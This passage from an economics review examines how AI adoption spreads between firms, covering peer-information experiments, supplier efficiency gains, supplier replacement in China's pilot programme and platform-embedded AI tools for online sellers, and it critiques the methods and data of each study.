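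Baumann and colleagues offer two reasons why managers would respond less to foreign peers. Foreign firms may not compete for the same buyers, and their experience may not show what AI would earn in another country. The researchers found larger domestic effects where they expected fiercer competition. For example, the effect was 0.84 among firms with low sales and 0.43 among those with high sales. The margins of error for these groups overlap widely, so the results don't show which reason is right.

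### Why plans are not adoption

The managers described their plans in the same interview in which they heard the figures, and Baumann and colleagues don't report what the firms later bought. Firms can drop a plan when they run short of money or can't find anyone to run the system. AI's share of investment can also rise simply because a firm cuts its spending on buildings. Hearing large percentages might also have prompted managers to name larger ones themselves, but then the foreign figure, which they heard last, should have had an effect too.

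A bigger limitation for studying diffusion is that most of the firms already used AI. Among these users, each point of domestic surprise raised the planned AI share by about 0.18 points. Among the 1,005 firms that didn't use AI, the rise was 0.02 points, which could not be distinguished from zero, and the information about domestic peers hardly changed what managers expected those peers to do. The estimated effect on whether a firm planned any AI investment was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that peers affect how much firms already using AI plan to spend on it, but it provides little evidence about first adoption.

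### How much of a partner effect peers could explain

The figures from Dahlke and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If a regression leaves out peers, its estimate for links to adopters rises by

$$b \times r \times \frac{s_{\text{peers}}}{s_{\text{links}}},$$

where $b$ is the effect of peers' adoption, $r$ is the correlation between the two kinds of exposure, and each $s$ is a standard deviation. For industry this gives 20.0 × 0.12 × (0.03/0.03) = 2.4 percentage points, and for the district 19.2 × 0.04 × (0.01/0.03) = 0.3 points. Without controls for either, the estimate for links would have been about 11.3 points instead of 8.6. Industry and district would account for roughly a quarter of it.

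The share could easily be larger for trade links, because trading partners tend to be near each other and depend on the same final markets. If both correlations were 0.3, industry and district would account for about half of the raw estimate. That half would reflect a mix of imitation and shared circumstances, not the influence of a trading partner.

The experiment's effect of 0.57 is large, but it measures the response to what managers believe about their peers, and they know little about them. Baumann and colleagues describe almost no relationship between actual AI investment in a country and managers' guesses about it, although the country averages in their chart show guesses rising by about 4 points for every 10 points of actual investment. Where managers' guesses differed, their expectations for the next year differed by only about three quarters as much. Outside an experiment, 10 points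 more investment by domestic peers might therefore raise a firm's planned AI share by 10 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.57, or about 1.7 points, instead of 5.7.

These forces should explain much less of an estimate if it comes from comparing firms in the same industry, region and year, or if it holds up when tested against placebo suppliers with the same peers and neighbours.

A placebo test would not rule out one kind of peer influence, which is copying among suppliers to the same carmaker. These suppliers often know each other, and Toyota put its suppliers into study groups. If one supplier copies another, its adoption will seem to follow the carmaker's. Researchers could check whether a supplier's adoption tracks that of the carmaker or that of its other suppliers.

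Cross-border trade could provide another test. If firms respond little to foreign peers, a Slovak supplier that adopts AI soon after its German buyer is probably not imitating German competitors. Few existing datasets allow the comparison, because national tax records don't identify foreign partners.

Peer influence can also hide a real partner effect. When a carmaker persuades one parts maker to adopt AI, competing parts makers may quickly adopt it too. If a researcher uses those competitors as placebo suppliers, their adoption will make the carmaker's influence look smaller than it was.

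## Supplier gains, supplier replacement and built-in AI tools

Placebo suppliers help to show whether an effect depends on a trade link, but such a link can produce an effect even when neither firm learns from the other. A carmaker's AI may make work easier for a supplier that has no AI, or the carmaker may replace that supplier with one that already uses it. A supplier can also get AI from its software company, whatever its buyers do.

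### Steadier orders for suppliers without AI

UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI* describes a 2025 working paper by Shucheng Miao, Christopher Tang and three colleagues, who studied 239 listed American manufacturers and 796 of their suppliers. They measured a manufacturer's commitment to AI by its job advertisements for AI skills, and a supplier's efficiency by its inventory turnover, the number of times a year it sells and replaces its stock. Suppliers were more efficient when their manufacturers had committed more to AI, and the gains were larger after two years. The researchers think the manufacturers' better forecasts led to steadier orders.

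Suppose a carmaker orders either 800 or 1,200 brake sets each week, with equal probability, and the parts maker has to make them before it knows which. To be sure of filling either order, the parts maker starts every week with 1,200 sets in stock, so it has 400 left over half the time, or 200 on average. The carmaker then uses AI to forecast its sales, evens out its production and orders either 950 or 1,050 sets a week. Without installing anything itself, the parts maker now needs only 1,050 sets and has 50 left over on average. It ties up less money in stock and needs less overtime.

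The best available figures for the size of the effect are in an earlier thesis on the same question, *Two Studies on the Artificial Intelligence Investments of Firms* (Miao, 2023). Miao combined job advertisements from 2010 to 2021 with supply links from FactSet Revere. Miao estimated the highest operating income each supplier could earn, given its number of employees, production costs and capital spending, and scored the supplier by how close it came to that figure. The average score was 0.66 out of a maximum of 1.

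When a manufacturer's AI score was one point higher, its suppliers' efficiency was 0.026 higher the following year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score (1.77 points) would therefore raise an average supplier's efficiency from 0.66 to about 0.71. In a second model, which accounts for the supplier's efficiency the year before, the estimate is 0.011. But 47% of any gain in that model carries over to the next year, so a lasting one-point rise in the AI score would eventually add about 0.020 (0.0107/(1 − 0.467)).

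Neither estimate is secure. The first doubles to 0.054 without controls for year and industry, so shared conditions clearly affect it, and the controls may not capture all of them. The second uses 582 instruments, built from earlier values of the same variables, for 1,914 observations. With so many instruments, the usual test of their validity has little power to detect a problem, and its near-perfect results here (0.974 to 1.000) are a warning sign.

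The thesis also has errors in its data tables. They list 1,914 as both the number of firms and the number of yearly observations, although the data cover firms over several years. They also put the average number of countries in which a manufacturer has suppliers at about 14,098, which is impossible. The thesis's first estimate halves to 0.013 when the effect is measured after two years instead of one, whereas the later working paper found larger gains after two years. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

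It is also unclear how many of these suppliers had no AI. Miao's listed controls include suppliers' size, age, profitability, physical assets and stock-market valuation, but not their own use of AI. Cen and colleagues found that suppliers hire AI staff after their buyers do, so some of the gain may come from AI the suppliers adopted themselves. UCLA Anderson Review reports larger gains among suppliers that emphasise research or operate in high-tech industries, and those suppliers are the most likely to have their own AI.

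Profit is also hard to interpret here, because a manufacturer that invests in AI may be growing, and a supplier that gets larger orders can earn more from the same staff and machines. Larger orders and steadier orders would both raise the efficiency score, but only steadier orders fit the forecasting explanation.

Researchers could separate these gains from adoption by dropping every supplier that hires AI staff or buys AI software during the study, then checking the remaining suppliers' stock product by product. If a parts maker benefits only from one carmaker's steadier orders, it should hold less stock of the brakes it makes for that carmaker and about as much as before for other buyers. If it has learned a better way to plan, its stock for other buyers should fall too. Order records would also show whether the carmaker's orders became steadier before the supplier's stock fell.

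### Changing suppliers instead of changing firms

A buyer that wants suppliers with AI can persuade its current suppliers to adopt it or find new ones that already use it. Suppose two carmakers have five suppliers each. The first uses AI, but only one of its suppliers does. The second doesn't use AI, but two of its suppliers do. The first carmaker takes on those two and drops two suppliers without AI, which start supplying the second carmaker instead.

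| | Suppliers with AI, before | Suppliers with AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker with AI | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Carmaker without AI | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All suppliers | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The share of the first carmaker's suppliers that use the technology rises from 20% to 60%, although no firm has newly adopted it. Both carmakers' suppliers now also appear to have copied their buyers, but this pattern comes only from sorting, that is, from which suppliers work with which carmaker.

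A simple sum separates replacement from adoption by existing suppliers. Let $n$ be the buyer's number of suppliers, which stays the same, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be 1 if a supplier uses AI before and after the change, and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the share of suppliers with AI is

$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{kept}}(A_1 - A_0) + \sum_{\text{added}}A_1 - \sum_{\text{dropped}}A_0\right].$$

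For the first carmaker, the rise is (0 + 2 − 0)/5 = 0.4, all from replacement. If one of the suppliers it kept had also adopted AI, the rise would have been 0.6, and only a third of it would have come from that supplier's adoption.

*Does Supply Chain Digitalization Policy Reshape Supplier Selection?* (2026) examines supplier replacement directly. In 2018 China's Ministry of Commerce and other agencies launched a supply-chain pilot programme with 266 firms and 55 cities. The firms had to modernise their own operations and their dealings with suppliers and buyers, and report on their progress. The study compares pilot firms with other listed Chinese firms between 2014 and 2023.

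After a firm joined the programme, the share of its new suppliers with an AI score above the median for listed firms in their industry rose by about 3.2 percentage points, relative to firms outside the programme. A supplier counts as new if it appears on a firm's published list of main suppliers one year but not the year before. Its AI score combines its AI patents with the number of AI terms in its annual report.

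The average share was only 4.3%, so a 3.2-point rise is large in proportion. But such a low average is odd when the threshold is a median. A likely reason is that most new suppliers aren't listed companies and publish no annual reports in which to count AI terms. If the study scores them as having little AI, the 3.2-point rise may partly reflect pilot firms switching to larger, listed suppliers.

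The effect across all of a firm's suppliers would be much smaller. If a pilot firm replaces a fifth of its suppliers each year, a 3.2-point rise in the share among new suppliers raises the share among all suppliers by about 0.6 points a year.

The year-by-year estimates don't match the main estimate, an average effect of 3.2 points. They rise from 0.3 points in 2019 to 1.1 in 2023, so even the largest is about a third of that average. The main estimate uses 4,843 yearly records and the year-by-year estimates use 33,118, although the paper describes a sample of 28,430. The larger sample may count years without usable supplier lists as zero, which would shrink a 3.2-point effect to about 0.5 points, close to the yearly estimates. The preprint also has unfilled placeholders where the number of pilot firms in each year should be.

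Only 4.1% of the records in the summary table come from pilot firms after they joined, and the same share of the main sample would be about 200 records. If each of those records involved three new suppliers, the whole effect would be about 19 suppliers. The estimates could both be zero for manufacturers and for large firms, where supplier replacement would matter most for the earlier cases.

Firms also applied to join the programme, and those chosen were larger, more profitable and better at AI than the rest. There was no gap before 2018, which is reassuring, but firms about to modernise their purchasing had good reason to apply, and those plans could explain a later gap. The paper describes Callaway and Sant'Anna's method as an extra check for firms that joined in different years, but later lists such estimators as suggestions for further work. The results are reasonable evidence that buyers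 sometimes select suppliers for their AI, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

Replacing suppliers can still lead to adoption. A parts maker that sees two others lose their contracts may install AI to keep its own, which is buyer pressure even if the carmaker never asks for anything. *Does Supply Chain Digitalization Policy Reshape Supplier Selection?* suggests that pilot firms may push suppliers to adopt in this way, but only as an inference that it doesn't test.

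*人工智能对供应商数字技术创新的供应链溢出效应研究*, a Chinese study of how AI policy affects suppliers' digital innovation, found that suppliers innovated more in digital technology when their buyers were located in government AI pilot zones. The effect was stronger when the buyer had more bargaining power, which is consistent with buyers pressuring suppliers to innovate. It was also stronger when the two firms were further apart, the opposite of what Cen and colleagues found for AI hiring in the United States. Pressure could also explain the distance result, because a buyer can put a demand in a contract with a distant supplier as easily as with a close one, whereas passing on know-how usually requires visits.

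Researchers can check for replacement by fixing each buyer's list of suppliers in advance and following those firms even after the buyer drops them. They should also record whether a new supplier had AI before it began to compete for the contract, because it may have adopted AI to win. To find out whether fear of being replaced leads the remaining suppliers to adopt AI, they could compare suppliers whose buyer had just dropped a competitor for lack of AI with similar suppliers whose buyer had dropped nobody.

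### AI built into online sellers' software

In the third case, firms get AI from a company they already pay. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that put generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 the tool could write product titles and create or edit images and videos. In July the platform added functions for running the business, such as daily performance reports, comparisons with competitors, and help with promotions and customer service.

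The platform's records show which sellers used the tool, when and for what. Barwick and colleagues point out that these records capture AI use at small firms that studies of job advertisements or patents miss.

The researchers matched sellers that used the tool with similar sellers that didn't, and compared how their sales changed between October 2023 and July 2025. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from more orders, since the average order grew by only about 3%. The smallest firms had the largest percentage gains.

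The sellers' activity suggests two reasons for the gains. First, adopters produced more product content and changed their listings more often, yet spent less staff time per order. The gains were largest for firms whose costs had been highest relative to sales. Second, adopters gave shoppers more information about their products, and gained most in markets where demand was hard to predict and buyers had trouble finding what suited them.

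Matching doesn't remove every difference between adopters and other sellers. For example, a seller about to launch a new product range has a reason to start using the tool that month, and the range would have raised its sales anyway. Barwick and colleagues also used instrumental variables, which can correct for this if the instrument is valid, and this analysis confirmed the results.

The platform may also have raised adopters' sales by sending their listings extra traffic. 辛 (2026) interviewed Chinese online sellers for *调查* ("Investigation") in the business magazine *Caijing* and found that those who used AI material in bulk could get more traffic for a time, because platforms were promoting such material. If the platform that Barwick and colleagues studied did this too, some of the 51.6% would reflect that promotion and not the quality of the listings.

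Adopters may also take orders from the sellers they are compared with, which would exaggerate their measured gains. Suppose an adopter and a matched non-adopter each sell 100 a month. If the adopter's sales rise to 125 and the other's fall to 82.5, the adopter ends up 51.5% ahead, although its own sales have risen by only 25%. Barwick and colleagues therefore looked at whole product categories. In those where shoppers had found products hardest to judge, existing firms sold more, more new sellers entered and more new products appeared. They conclude that AI enlarged these markets and didn't merely move sales between sellers. Some sales could still have moved between sellers within a growing category.

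Nordqvist (2026), in *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers*, adds that higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profit, because sellers also have to pay for advertising, delivery and returns. For example, the cosmetics brand Proya told 辛 that shoppers clicked on its AI-edited videos about 2.4 times as often as on those edited by people. But those clicks led to purchases only about two thirds as often, and the return on investment barely matched that of the human-edited videos.

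Small sellers as a group may not be catching up either. Caijing's *AI全面入局618* (2026), a report on China's June shopping festival, describes leading brands moving ahead with AI while small sellers struggled to attract shoppers. This is consistent with the finding that small adopters gained most in proportion, because a large shop can add more sales with a smaller percentage rise. A 50% rise for a shop that sells 20,000 yuan a month adds 10,000 yuan, while a 5% rise for one that sells 10 million adds 500,000.

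### What drove sellers to adopt

The tool was available to every firm on the platform, inside software the firm already used. It was free for the first month and then cost 99 yuan, about $14, a month. A seller didn't have to train a model, connect its data or hire anyone.

In the earlier demonstration example, the parts maker had to believe success was at least 56% likely before buying the inspection system. The required probability is much lower here. Suppose a shop has monthly sales of 20,000 yuan and keeps 10% of any extra sales as profit. If the tool raises its sales by 51.6%, the shop earns another 1,032 yuan a month, so paying the 99 yuan is worthwhile if it thinks the chance of that gain is above 10%. It can also use the free month to find out whether the tool works, so it has little need to watch a trading partner try it first.

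Platforms also have their own reasons to encourage adoption. Caijing reports that the large Chinese platforms released AI tools for sellers around the 2026 festival because heavy shopping then can quickly increase the use of any new tool. A seller that started using AI in June might therefore have been influenced more by the timing of the platform's release than by its buyers or suppliers.

Partners may still matter after the first month. Barwick and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI business assistant helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and harmed those who weren't, because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice. A trading partner can't do much to help a shop subscribe, but it could help the shop tell good suggestions from bad ones. Ready-made tools thus seem to make learning from partners less important for starting to use AI, but perhaps not for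 using it well.

### How influence moves to the software supplier

Trading partners still have some influence when shops use ready-made tools, because the platform that sells them the software is itself a trading partner. It decides what the AI can do, when sellers get it and how much it costs. *E-commerce firms rush to leverage smart tech* (Fan, 2025) reports that 1688, Alibaba's trading platform for businesses, chose to integrate the Chinese company DeepSeek's model and offer related services to merchants. A merchant there could start using DeepSeek's technology without comparing it with anything else.

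The tool that Barwick and colleagues studied also suggests products and suppliers, so it could change who trades with whom. Suppose it tends to recommend suppliers with detailed product listings, and suppliers that use AI write more detailed ones. Shops that follow the recommendations would then end up with suppliers that use AI. Trade records would show AI users buying from AI users, even though neither side had influenced the other's adoption. This hypothetical case combines the second and third problems and would be very hard to detect from tax records alone.

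Ordinary studies of trading partners would also have trouble measuring the platform's influence, because if every seller gets access in the same month, there are no sellers without access to compare them with. The pandemic studies had the same problem. Giving sellers access at different times, preferably in random order, would help. This is feasible, since *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) used randomised experiments to study generative AI on an online retail platform.

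Researchers could separate the platform's influence from that of other partners by comparing sellers that received access on the same day. If sellers whose buyers or suppliers already used the tool started sooner than sellers whose similar partners did not use it, those partners probably influenced them. If both groups started at the same rate, but adoption jumped whenever the platform cut the price or added a function, the influence came from the platform as software supplier. The platform's usage logs, joined to pre-April 2024 records of who trades with whom, would be enough for a first attempt.
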